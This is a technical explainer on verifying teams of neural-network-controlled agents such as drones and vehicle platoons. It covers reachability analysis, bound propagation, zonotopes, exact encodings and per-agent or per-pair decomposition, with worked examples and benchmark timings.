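# Reachability and assume-guarantee verification of multiple agents controlled by neural networks

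## What has to be proved about a team of neural-controlled agents?

Formally verifying a team of neural-controlled agents means proving mathematically that a group of machines, each controlled by a trained neural network, meets a stated requirement in every situation that a model of the group allows. The machines may be drones, cars in a convoy or the generating areas of a power grid. The usual requirement is that they never collide or never leave a safe operating range. Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the group could reach and checks whether it overlaps with the unsafe states. Assume-guarantee reasoning instead proves each agent safe under a contract that states how its neighbours are assumed to behave.

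Engineers use neural networks as controllers because a network can imitate an optimising controller with less computation. However, Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) point out in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that small disturbances at a network's input can have large effects, and that in a team those effects spread from one agent to the next.

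### The set-up, for a small drone team

In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) flew six Crazyflie quadrotors, which are very small research drones, through cluttered indoor and outdoor spaces at up to 2 metres per second. A compact neural network on board each drone turns sensor readings directly into four rotor thrusts. Each drone is an *agent*, a unit that senses and acts separately from the others.

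An agent's *state* is the list of numbers that a model needs to predict the agent's motion. Chiu and colleagues use 18 numbers per drone, for position, velocity, rotation rate and orientation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses six, three for position and three for velocity. Its model treats pitch, roll and thrust as commands that take effect immediately, so a proof about the model doesn't cover failures that happen while a real drone is still tilting.

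The *policy* is the function, here the network, that maps what an agent observes to its action. It runs at fixed intervals, each called a *control step*. In *CrazyMARL* (2025), a project on quadrotors that carry a load together on cables, the policy runs 250 times a second, so a control step lasts 4 milliseconds. Whether a requirement holds can depend on how the network updates its action. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Three tools proved that a network controlling a pendulum meets its requirement when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which models the network as acting continuously, found that the same network violates the requirement.

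A *disturbance* is any influence on the motion that the policy does not choose, such as wind. A worst-case proof needs a limit on it. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, write one control step as

next state = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) · δ

where x is the current state, F(x) the motion that the physics produces, u(x) the network's output, δ the length of the step and ε any value from a fixed set of allowed disturbances. Since ε can take many values, a single state has a whole set of possible successors. A gust stronger than anything in the set falls outside the proof.

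The action changes the state, and the new state feeds back into the network. Everett and colleagues call this a *neural feedback loop*; others call it a "neural feedback system" or "neural network control system". Checking the network alone is easier than checking the whole loop, but it proves less. For example, one can show that a policy never selects "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. But Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can pass such a test at every step and still end in an accident, because errors compound over a long run.

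The *joint state* of a team is a single vector that stacks the states of all its agents. Six drones with six variables each have a joint state of 36 numbers. In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) use the term "multi-agent neural feedback loop" for the resulting system, in which every agent moves under its own policy.

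### Whose states each policy reads

Gates and colleagues sort team controllers into three architectures. Under *centralised* control, each agent's action depends on the states of all agents. Under *distributed* control, it depends on the states of some of the other agents (its neighbours). Under *decentralised* control, it depends only on the agent's own state. Robotics papers often use "decentralised" more loosely, for any team without a central computer. Chiu and colleagues and *CrazyMARL* both use the word this way, but their teams are distributed by Gates and colleagues' definition. Each of Chiu and colleagues' drones receives the positions and velocities of its two closest neighbours by radio, and the drones in *CrazyMARL* use the measured positions of their teammates.

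The difference matters for a proof because a decentralised drone's future depends only on its own start and disturbances, so one can compute where it might go without knowing anything about the rest of the team. Two such drones can still collide, since neither reacts to the other. Under distributed control, a drone's future also depends on its neighbours' futures, which depend on their own neighbours' in turn. Agents can also be coupled physically. For example, a load hung on cables pulls on both drones that carry it, whatever inputs their policies use. *LEARN* is harder still because a drone's two closest neighbours change during the flight. Gates and colleagues fix each agent's neighbours in advance, while *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) lets the neighbourhoods depend on the state.

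Chiu and colleagues trained one policy in simulation and copied it to every drone. This is called *parameter sharing*. All agents run the same network with the same weights, but they act differently because each uses its own observations. A verifier then has only one set of weights to analyse, but the joint state is just as large.

### What the team must do

The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbance. Everett and colleagues define it step by step:

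R(0) = X₀ and R(t+1) = f(R(t))

Here X₀ is the set of allowed starting states, and f applies one control step to every state in the set. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, that a guarantee covers. In the quadrotor experiment it was 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight.

Under an *avoid* requirement, no reachable set up to the horizon may contain a bad state. For the drones, a joint state is bad if any two drones are too close. Under a *reach* requirement, the system must enter a goal set. Most practical tasks need both, because a team could avoid every collision by never taking off. Definitions of the combined *reach-avoid* requirement differ on when the system must be in the goal. Everett and colleagues require every possible state at the last step to lie in the goal. Akinwande and colleagues require each start to have some step, not necessarily the last, at which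 every state reachable from that start lies in the goal. A drone that crosses its goal and flies out again can satisfy the second definition but not the first.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two common ways to check such a requirement. One is to compute the reachable sets, then test whether they touch the avoid set and whether they lie inside the goal. The other is to encode the requirement as extra layers at the end of the model and test for feasibility.

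These step-by-step definitions cover only the instants at each step. If two drones approach head-on, each at 2 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 40 centimetres in a step of 0.1 seconds. That is about four times the width of a Crazyflie, so in such a model the drones could pass through each other between two checked instants. At 250 steps a second, the distance shrinks by only 1.6 centimetres per step, and a slightly larger safety distance compensates for that. The alternative is a model in which time is continuous and the command changes only at set instants, as in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023).

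### Why test flights are not a proof, and why a proof attempt can end in "unknown"

A thousand flights without a collision show only that those thousand starts were safe, each with one particular sequence of gusts. Testing can expose a failure but cannot prove there are none, because there are infinitely many allowed starts and random sampling may rarely reach the ones that fail. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a model airplane, the tool JuliaReach exposed a violation by starting from the highest allowed value of every variable. For six drones with six variables each, trying every combination of highest and lowest values would take 2³⁶ runs, about 69 billion, even without varying the wind, and could still miss the worst start, which may not be at an extreme.

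The exact reachable set would show whether the system can reach a bad state, but it usually cannot be computed. Gates and colleagues note that reachability is undecidable in general, even for linear systems in discrete time, so no algorithm can answer every case. Practical methods compute an *over-approximation*, which is a simpler set (such as a box) that contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no bad states, the system cannot reach one. Over-approximation therefore makes a method *sound*, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe.

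If the box touches a bad state, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that cannot occur. Dong and colleagues give an example with one moving agent and one stationary agent. The moving agent passes the stationary one on the left from some starting states and on the right from others. A convex set, meaning one without dents or holes, that contains both groups of paths also contains the space between them, where the stationary agent is. The forward check therefore fails, even though no simulated run ends in a collision. A backward analysis, which starts from the collision and works out which states could have led to it, proves the same pair safe.

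The competition therefore records three verdicts: verified, falsified and unknown. In its quadrotor benchmark, a single drone with 12 state variables must climb to a set altitude and hold it, over a 5-second horizon. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although simulations indicated that the controller was correct. It verified the same controller only after its developers cut the starting range of six variables from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. An "unknown" is therefore weak evidence that a controller is unsafe, and a proof covers only the starting states included in the analysis.

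### Four kinds of guarantee

Papers on drone teams use the word "safe" for results of very different strength.

A *proof over a bounded horizon* shows that no allowed combination of starting state and disturbances leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. The horizons are often short. Gates and colleagues computed reachable sets for a platoon of nine vehicles over five steps of 0.1 seconds, or half a second of driving. Such a result doesn't cover the sixth step or any later one unless the final set lies inside the starting set, in which case the same argument can be repeated indefinitely.

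A *proof for all time* usually rests on induction. Dong and colleagues compute an over-approximation of the relative positions from which two agents would collide at the next step. If all of these positions are already collisions, two agents that start apart will never collide, provided they stay within the analysed region. Zhou and colleagues work towards the same kind of result with certificates, which are functions whose values show that a system stays safe and settles towards its target. They represent the certificates as neural networks, which then need verification too.

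A *probability bound* limits how often a violation happens. If 1,000 independent simulated flights all end without a collision, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a collision is below about 0.3% per flight. That can still mean 30 collisions in 10,000 flights. The bound also holds only for starts and winds drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, whereas a worst-case proof holds for every start and wind in the stated sets.

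*Empirical agreement* means that the runs somebody tried went well. *LEARN* reports results of this kind for six drones in real flight and 24 in simulation. Its training used a barrier function, a standard tool for enforcing safety, but only to shape the reward, so no component corrects an unsafe action in flight. Verification papers also report empirical agreement, commonly by plotting simulated runs inside the computed reachable sets. This is a useful test of the software, but the proof has to come from the mathematics that produced the sets.

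### How the problem grows with the team

N drones with six state variables each have a joint state of 6N variables, and N(N−1)/2 pairs of them could collide.

| Drones | Variables in the joint state | Pairs that could collide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 15 |
| 10 | 60 | 45 |
| 24 | 144 | 276 |

As a team grows, the number of joint states increases far faster than the number of pairs. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives a million cells for one drone and 10³⁶ for six, far too many for any method that works through a grid. Gates and colleagues measured the effect on a method without a grid by analysing a platoon of vehicles, each with three variables, as one joint system. The analysis took 4 seconds for one vehicle, 75 for two, 563 for three, 3,637 for four and 41,025 (more than 11 hours) for five, whose joint state has just 15 variables.

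Dimension is only part of the difficulty. Everett and colleagues bounded the reachable sets of a 270-variable model of a space station component in about 25 seconds, using a faster and looser method. That system has linear dynamics and a single network. A drone team has a network controlling each drone, and its safe region has holes where drones would collide. If each pair can pass on either side, six drones have up to 2¹⁵, or 32,768, passing patterns, and a single convex set that covers several of them is likely to cover collisions as well.

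Checking 276 pairs looks far more manageable than checking one system with 144 variables, and checking 24 agents one at a time looks easier still. But a check on two drones alone has to allow for the possibility that one swerves into the other while avoiding a third. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question when verifying each agent separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

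## How are the reachable states of one neural controller computed, and why do the bounds loosen over time?

Reachability methods for teams build on a calculation for a single agent and its network. The calculation carries a set of states through one control step, then repeats from the result. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, break a step into four operations:

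1. Enclose all outputs that the network can produce over the current set of states.
2. Pair these outputs with the states, preserving as far as possible which state goes with which output.
3. Enclose everything the physics can produce from these pairs while the command stays constant, both during the step and at its end.
4. Drop the command and use the end states as the next starting set.

The result stays sound however many times the loop runs. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show this by induction in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. If the current set contains every reachable state, and the next set contains every successor of the current set, then the next set contains every state reachable one step later. This argument does not limit how large the sets become.

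The size of the bounds depends heavily on how states are paired with commands. Some early methods first found the range of possible commands, then applied both extremes from every state. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, object that hardly any real controller would use both extremes in every state. If a controller brakes a drone when it is fast and accelerates it when it is slow, such a calculation also includes the states that a fast drone would reach by accelerating.

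### A one-variable example

Consider a system with one state variable x and a network of two neurons:

x′ = x − 0.5 · (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

Here x′ is the next state, and ReLU(z), which many networks apply in each neuron, is the larger of z and 0. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, the next state is 0.5x. A starting set [−r, r] therefore shrinks to [−0.5r, 0.5r].

*Interval arithmetic* keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It puts both ReLU terms in [0, r], their difference in [−r, r] and the next state in [−1.5r, 1.5r]. Reaching the upper bound would require x = r and ReLU(−x) = r at the same time, but ReLU(−x) = r only when x = −r. The method allows this impossible combination because it does not track the dependency between x and the two neurons. Its sets therefore grow by half at every step, although the real system settles at zero.

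*Linear bound propagation* bounds each neuron by straight-line functions of the network's input instead of by fixed numbers. CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. Suppose that a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, so its slope is u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin and may have any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, both neurons in the example satisfy

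0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5r

where z is x for one neuron and −x for the other. The network's output then lies between x − 0.5r and x + 0.5r, and the next state between 0.5x − 0.25r and 0.5x + 0.25r. Only now does the calculation insert the range of x, which gives [−0.75r, 0.75r]. The bound is tighter because terms in x could cancel first.

For a general slope, the radius after one step is (1 − 0.5α)r. Starting from r = 1, the methods compare as follows:

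| Method | Radius after one step | Radius after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5 | 7.59 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| True set | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can safely search for the best one. A refinement called α-CROWN does this with gradient methods like those used to train networks. In most networks, even the best slopes leave some gap between the bounds and the true range of outputs.

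*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rules to any formula made of supported operations, such as additions, sines and ReLUs. The policy and the physics can go into one formula, and the linear bounds propagate through both, which preserves much of the link between a state and its command.

### Curved sets for curved behaviour

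A *zonotope* is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. States and commands can share factors, which also preserves part of the link between them. Zonotopes are convex, but a network can map a box of inputs to a shape with dents. *Polynomial zonotopes* also allow powers and products of the factors, so their outlines can curve inwards.

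Kochdumper and colleagues replace each neuron's function with a parabola plus an error band. Over [−r, r], their parabola (z + r)²/(4r) exceeds ReLU(z) by at most r/4, whereas the two lines with slope 0.5 are r/2 apart. In the example, subtracting one neuron from the other cancels the squared terms, and the first step gives a radius of 0.625r instead of 0.75r. However, the description of the set grows with every layer, and shortening it loosens the set again.

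A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval that covers its error, and it works well for smooth physics. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses Taylor models for the physics and CROWN for the network, and runs many such calculations in parallel on graphics processors (GPUs). The main weakness of Taylor models is that the error interval can grow quickly. Kochdumper and colleagues blame the interval for the long running times of two older tools, POLAR and Verisig 2.0. On a cruise-control benchmark, they report 312 seconds for POLAR and 1,512 for Verisig 2.0, compared with 2 for polynomial zonotopes. They took the times for the two older tools from earlier publications, so the hardware may differ, though probably not by a factor of 100 in speed.

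Xie and Alanwar identify a limit of Taylor expansions that raising the polynomial's degree cannot overcome. A Taylor expansion is built around one point and converges only up to the distance of the nearest singularity, a real or complex point where the function blows up. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) is finite on all of [−1, 1] but has singularities at ±0.2i. At degree 10, its Taylor enclosure was 30 million times as wide as the true range, and higher degrees made it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval, gave an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Taylor expansions of sigmoid neurons have the same problem on wide sets. When the physics and the controller are polynomials, the Taylor and Chebyshev methods give identical results.

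### Exact answers and their cost

A *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU exactly. For a neuron with input z between l and u and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − l·(1 − b), with b either 0 or 1.

Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and b = 0 forces y = 0. A solver then finds the smallest and largest possible values of each state variable after the step. In the example, it returns the exact bounds, ±0.5r. The method still has to enclose nonlinear physics between piecewise-linear surfaces, so for a real drone only the network is represented exactly.

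The difficulty comes from the choices of b. A neuron is *undecided* if its input can be positive or negative over the current set. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the exact output set of a ReLU network with v neurons can have up to 2ᵛ convex pieces. Deciding whether some input in a box makes a ReLU network violate a linear constraint on its output is NP-complete. A known violating input can be checked quickly, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle the question in polynomial time for every network.

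This is the worst case. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested a benchmark with a unicycle-like car and a 500-neuron controller, and found only 7 undecided neurons in a first pass over the whole horizon, which leaves at most 128 combinations. Small starting sets make exact analysis much easier than the size of the network suggests.

The number of undecided neurons grows with the horizon because each step adds another copy of the network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) represents the exact set as a *hybrid zonotope*, a zonotope in which some factors can take only two values. To limit the hybrid zonotope's size, the method ranks all undecided neurons across the horizon, treats the highest-ranked ones exactly, and replaces the ReLU graph of each of the others with a triangle that contains it.

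*Semidefinite programs* lie between linear bounds and exact encodings in tightness. A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The program treats the products in the last condition as new variables and requires the matrix of products to be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of true products is. This captures relations between neurons that are lost when each neuron is bounded separately, but it is slow. Everett and colleagues found that the running time grew steeply with depth and exceeded 800 seconds for a network with ten layers of five neurons each. Their linear-programming method stayed below 0.75 seconds.

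### How small errors become large ones

In the example, linear bounds with α = 0.5 overestimate the radius by a factor of 1.5 in one step. After five steps the factor is 7.6, because each step starts from a set that is already too large. In real networks the growth can accelerate, because a larger set leaves more neurons undecided and widens the gaps between their bounds.

With two or more variables, the bounds also loosen because upright boxes fit rotated sets poorly. Suppose the example has a second variable, which the controller halves in the same way, and the physics then turns the state by 45 degrees in each step. The starting set is a square that reaches from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step, the true set is a smaller square standing on its corner. The smallest upright box around it has a half-width of 0.71 and twice the area. The next step halves and turns this whole box,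 including the corners that lie outside the true set, and encloses the result in another box. After eight steps, the true set is upright again, with a half-width of 1/256. The boxes give 1/16, which is 16 times too wide in each direction, even though each step used the smallest possible upright box.

This is the *wrapping effect*. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) names it as the reason errors often compounded rapidly when researchers connected an analysis of the network directly to an analysis of the physics. Zonotopes avoid the loss in this example because one can rotate them exactly. Boxes remain popular because they need only two numbers per variable.

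### Splitting the set

Splitting the starting set of the one-variable example at zero leaves no undecided neurons in either half, so linear bounds become exact. Interval arithmetic improves more slowly. The radius of its interval after the first step falls from 1.5r to r with two pieces, and to 0.56r with 16 equal pieces. It still loses the dependency within each piece, but over a smaller range.

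Everett and colleagues measured the effect on a system with two state variables and a network with two layers of five neurons. Error here means the excess area of the computed box, relative to the smallest box around sampled states.

| Method | Time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 0.63 | 848 |
| Linear programs, 16 pieces | 9.87 | 19.87 |
| Semidefinite program | 20.31 | 206 |
| Semidefinite program, 16 pieces | 347.14 | 19.35 |

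With splitting, the cruder linear programs gave bounds ten times tighter than the semidefinite program did without it, in half the time. When both used splitting, the semidefinite program took 35 times as long as the linear programs, and its bounds were only slightly tighter. Only the linear programs without splitting failed to verify the requirement over five steps.

This example is a favourable case because it has only two variables. Halving each variable's range gives 4 pieces here, but 64 for a single drone with six variables.

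*Branch and bound* therefore splits only where necessary. The verifier bounds the requirement over the whole set and, if the result is inconclusive, cuts the set in two and repeats the check on each part. It discards the parts it proves safe and stops if it finds a real violation. It can also split an undecided neuron into a positive and a negative case instead of cutting the set. Plain linear bounds cannot fully use such a split, so the extension β-CROWN adds it to the bound as a penalty term with an adjustable weight. Li and colleagues report that GPUs can process tens of thousands of parts at once. They regard this as the main advantage over MILP solvers and semidefinite programming, which make little use of GPUs.

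### Bounding several steps at once

Another remedy is to chain several steps together and bound the final state directly as a function of the starting state, without drawing a box between steps. In the rotating example, eight chained steps amount to a full turn and eight halvings, so the bound is exactly 1/256. Verifiers call this *symbolic* analysis, and they call the version with a box after each step *concrete* analysis.

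The amount of computation is a larger problem. For physics that is linear apart from constant terms, *BernBRS* (2026) merges a whole run into one deep network without approximation. Each control step adds as many layers as the controller has hidden layers, plus one for the limits on the action. Ten steps of a controller with two hidden layers become a network with 30 such layers. With MILPs, every extra step adds another set of yes-or-no choices.

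In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues combine chaining with branch and bound. They enclose the nonlinear physics between linear bounds, which lets CROWN-style propagation run through the physics and network together over the whole horizon. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, first makes a concrete pass to find rough ranges, then tightens the ranges at the steps where the check fails. It can also split the set at an intermediate step, such as step 15 if the states don't spread out until then. With the same number of parts, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, but took 15 to 25% longer to run.

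CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 benchmark instances, more than any of the five tools compared with it. CORA, which uses zonotopes, came second with 8. But four of the 12 requirements are false, and those instances counted as solved once a tool had computed their reachable sets. Of the eight true requirements, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. The comparison modeled physics in discrete steps, so these proofs don't cover what happens between steps. No tool solved the discrete-time version of the quadrotor with 12 variables.

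CLIPPER was much faster than the MILP tools. On the unicycle benchmark, it took 79 seconds, while the faster of two MILP tools took 3,941. CORA took only 13. The suspected cause of CLIPPER's slower time is the wrapping effect, since CLIPPER reports boxes and the car's turning rotates the set. CLIPPER did not split a neuron on any of these benchmarks. Most of the error came from the physics, so a better network verifier alone would have helped little.

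A test with a much larger network was less encouraging. The system is an emergency brake whose controller works from camera images, and an earlier study had left 3,868 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, but 1,105 of those were settled without analyzing the network, by a simple argument about how far the car can roll even if the network never brakes.

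### Working from both ends

Computing from both ends of the horizon also shortens the chain of steps. The FABRIC strategy of Akinwande and colleagues divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the starting set and B backward steps from the goal or the unsafe set, so errors build up over F steps and B steps separately. The same kind of backward set also applies to collisions between two moving agents.

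Because of disturbances, FABRIC needs two kinds of backward set. To prove that the system avoids unsafe states, FABRIC must over-approximate the set of states from which the system *may* reach one. To prove that the system reaches its goal, FABRIC must under-approximate the set of states from which the system *must* reach the goal under every possible disturbance, because any state wrongly included could miss the goal. FABRIC proves avoidance if the forward set after F steps lies entirely outside the first backward set and no forward set up to that step contains an unsafe state. It proves that the system reaches its goal if the forward set after F steps lies inside the second backward set.

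Backward steps take a lot of computation. Because the location of the earlier states is unknown, the solver begins with the system's whole operating range, over which its bounds are very loose. FABRIC computes a first box, takes it as the new range and repeats until the box hardly shrinks. On a benchmark for controlling a rigid body's orientation, this cut the box's volume about 200-fold but took 4 to 15 times as long. For the goal, FABRIC samples states to propose a box, then runs a forward analysis to confirm that every state in it reaches the target. For these reasons, FABRIC uses forward analysis for at least three quarters of the horizon.

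The times for the largest networks, in seconds, show when this pays off:

| System | Largest network | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 3 layers of 200 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 1 layer of 1,000 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Orientation control | 3 layers of 128 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

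On the unicycle, FABRIC is up to 7.6 times faster than forward analysis for a single requirement. But FABRIC needs a separate run for each of the two requirements, while one forward run proves both. When both are counted, FABRIC is 3.7 times faster on the unicycle and takes twice as long as forward analysis on orientation control. The division between forward and backward steps was set by hand, and choosing it automatically is left to future work.

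## Can the joint problem be split by agent or by pair?

A team's joint state has too many variables for the calculations used for a single agent. Two methods avoid this by dividing the team into smaller problems. Reach-SDP-MA (Gates et al., 2023) computes each agent's next reachable set from the current sets of that agent and its neighbours. ReBAR (Dong et al., 2024) works backwards from a collision between two agents and repeats this for every pair.

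### Forwards, one agent at a time

Reach-SDP-MA requires linear physics. One control step of agent i has the form

next xᵢ = Aᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + Bᵢuᵢ + wᵢ

The sum is over the agent's neighbours j. The matrix Aᵢⱼ describes how a neighbour's state physically affects agent i, uᵢ is the network's command, and wᵢ is a known outside input. The command also depends only on the agent and its neighbours, so the rest of the team does not affect agent i within a single step.

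The method keeps one box per agent. To find agent i's next box, it takes the current boxes of agent i and its neighbours and solves one semidefinite program for each face. The box for a vehicle with three state variables has six faces, so it needs six programs per step.

Each program adds up three quadratic expressions:

1. The first is a weighted sum of terms (x − l)(h − x), where l and h are the lowest and highest values of an input variable x. It is never negative inside the input boxes.
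2. The second encodes the ReLU relations from the previous section. It is never negative for values that the network can really produce.
3. The third is positive exactly when the next state lies beyond the face.

The solver adjusts the weights and pushes the face inwards as far as it can while keeping the total at or below zero. The first two expressions cannot be negative, so the third cannot be positive, which means no reachable state lies beyond the face. The same scheme can handle limits on the command by encoding them as two extra ReLU layers.

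Gates and colleagues timed this on a platoon in which each vehicle reads only the state of the vehicle ahead. Each network has two hidden layers of 15 neurons.

| Vehicles | Split by agent (s) | One joint system (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 4.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.04 | 75.39 | 11 |
| 3 | 11.60 | 562.94 | 49 |
| 4 | 14.17 | 3,636.62 | 257 |
| 5 | 20.82 | 41,025.05 | 1,970 |

The split analysis takes about 4 seconds per vehicle, and the work for different vehicles can run in parallel. It is faster than the joint analysis because each of its programs contains only the 30 hidden neurons of one vehicle, while each joint program contains all 150, and the computation needed to solve a semidefinite program rises steeply with its size. Both analyses solve the same number of programs, since five vehicles have 15 state variables and therefore 30 faces, whether they are bounded by five small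 boxes or one large one.

A platoon is also the most favourable case for splitting, because each vehicle has only one neighbour. If every agent read every other agent's state, each program would again contain the whole team's state.

In the nine-vehicle run over five steps, every vehicle started within 0.1 metres of its intended gap and within 0.05 m/s of 20 m/s, and the platoon's target speed then dropped by 2 m/s. In this model, the effect of the change moves back one vehicle per step. It reaches the fifth vehicle at the fifth step, so the run doesn't show how vehicles six to nine respond, and adding steps would make the test harder than adding vehicles would.

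The second example is a power network with four generating areas in a row. Each area has four state variables: rotor angle, frequency, mechanical power and valve position. The areas differ in their physics. They also influence each other through the power lines, which shows that the method can handle physical coupling. Each area uses a separate neural network for each neighbour, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, and adds the networks' outputs. For the two middle areas, the method merges two such networks into one with 40 hidden neurons. The analysis covered three one-second steps after a sudden change in load.

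In both examples, Gates and colleagues plotted simulated runs inside the computed sets, but they did not check the sets against a safety requirement, such as a minimum gap or a permitted frequency range. The examples therefore show which states the vehicles and areas can reach, but not that those states meet such a requirement.

The method can also allow for small errors in the model. If an agent's own matrices lie between a few known extremes, the program includes one constraint for each combination of extremes, and the resulting box is valid for all matrices in between. A variant of the platoon example allowed errors of 1%, which made its boxes larger.

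### What separate boxes leave out

A box for each agent records where each agent can be, but not which positions can occur together. Suppose that a leading car is off its planned position by x metres and stays off by x. The car behind it is off by y, and at each step it corrects half of the difference:

next x = x and next y = 0.5x + 0.5y

The cars start with errors x and y, each between −1 and 1 metre. The error in the gap between the cars, x − y, halves at every step, so it falls from at most 2 metres at the start to at most 6.25 centimetres after five steps.

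Separate boxes for the two cars don't capture how the gap returns towards its intended size. If the leader is 1 metre ahead of plan, the follower gradually moves 1 metre ahead as well, so each car's error still ranges over almost the whole interval from −1 to 1. The smallest boxes therefore always stay the same size, and together they still allow the leader to be 1 metre ahead while the follower is 1 metre behind. After five steps the gap is within 10 centimetres of its intended size, but no pair of boxes can prove this, even if computed exactly.

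Gates and colleagues conclude that the split method is much faster than the joint one "whilst producing the same bounds". Their paper reports running times for both methods but no bounds to compare, and the joint runs stop at five vehicles. The claim is plausible for a single step. The starting set is a combination of separate boxes, and an agent's next state depends only on its own box and its neighbours' boxes, so an exact calculation would give the same bounds either way. The semidefinite programs are not exact, and a joint program could give slightly tighter bounds because it can also use relations between the neurons of different agents. Its bounds cannot be looser, since it could give those relations a weight of zero.

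Over several steps, the answer depends on what the joint analysis carries forward. If it encloses the joint state in a box after each step, it discards the same information as the split analysis, and the two should agree closely. If it carries a zonotope, it can keep the link between x and y and prove the 6.25 centimetres. Equal bounds from the box and split analyses would therefore mean only that both had lost the same information.

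Choosing different variables can restore part of it. If the state contains the gap error g = x − y instead of y, the update is simply

next g = 0.5g

and an ordinary box shrinks as it should. The platoon model does this, because one of each vehicle's three variables is the error in its distance to the vehicle ahead. A collision is then a condition on a single variable of a single agent. The speeds remain in separate boxes, however. If two neighbouring vehicles can each be driving at 18 to 20 metres per second, the boxes allow a speed difference of 2 metres per second. This adds up to 20 centimetres to the possible gap error at every step, even if the follower always matches the leader's speed.

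Boxes can also lose links between a single agent's state variables. In *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) analysed platoons of 3 to 12 vehicles that must steer round a fixed obstacle. With plain boxes, the analysis took less than 0.03 seconds but could not prove that the vehicles miss the obstacle. Gould et al. then added bounds on combinations of variables, such as position plus velocity. For example, a vehicle's position and velocity might each lie between 0 and 2, with a sum of at most 2.1. At the face of the box where the position is 2, the velocity can then be at most 0.1, so that face moves outwards slowly.

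With the extra variables, the proof succeeded for all platoon sizes. It took 0.03 seconds for three vehicles and 35 seconds for twelve. CORA's zonotopes also succeeded, in 3 and 13 seconds. The experiment used conventional controllers instead of neural networks and covered collisions with the obstacle but not between vehicles. The gap between two vehicles could be added as an extra variable, which would provide the link that a proof about collisions between them needs.

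A joint analysis can remain practical as the team grows. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) treats a platoon as one system and bounds its state with a single large box. For 50 vehicles with 200 state variables and a horizon of 1.5 seconds, a fast version took 2.4 seconds and a tighter one took 46 seconds. POLAR took 4,256 seconds on a simplified version of the same problem, and JuliaReach failed with 20 or more vehicles. The model includes a nonlinear limit on acceleration, which Reach-SDP-MA can't handle because it requires linear physics.

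Only the leader uses a neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The other 49 vehicles follow a simple rule based on differences in position and speed. The experiment therefore shows that boxes scale to many vehicles, but not that they scale to many networks. The only results given for 50 vehicles are running times.

### Backwards, one pair at a time

Convex forward sets could not prove safety in the first section's example, where an agent can pass a stationary one on either side. Dong and colleagues computed those sets with exact mixed-integer programs, so loose bounds on the network did not cause the failure.

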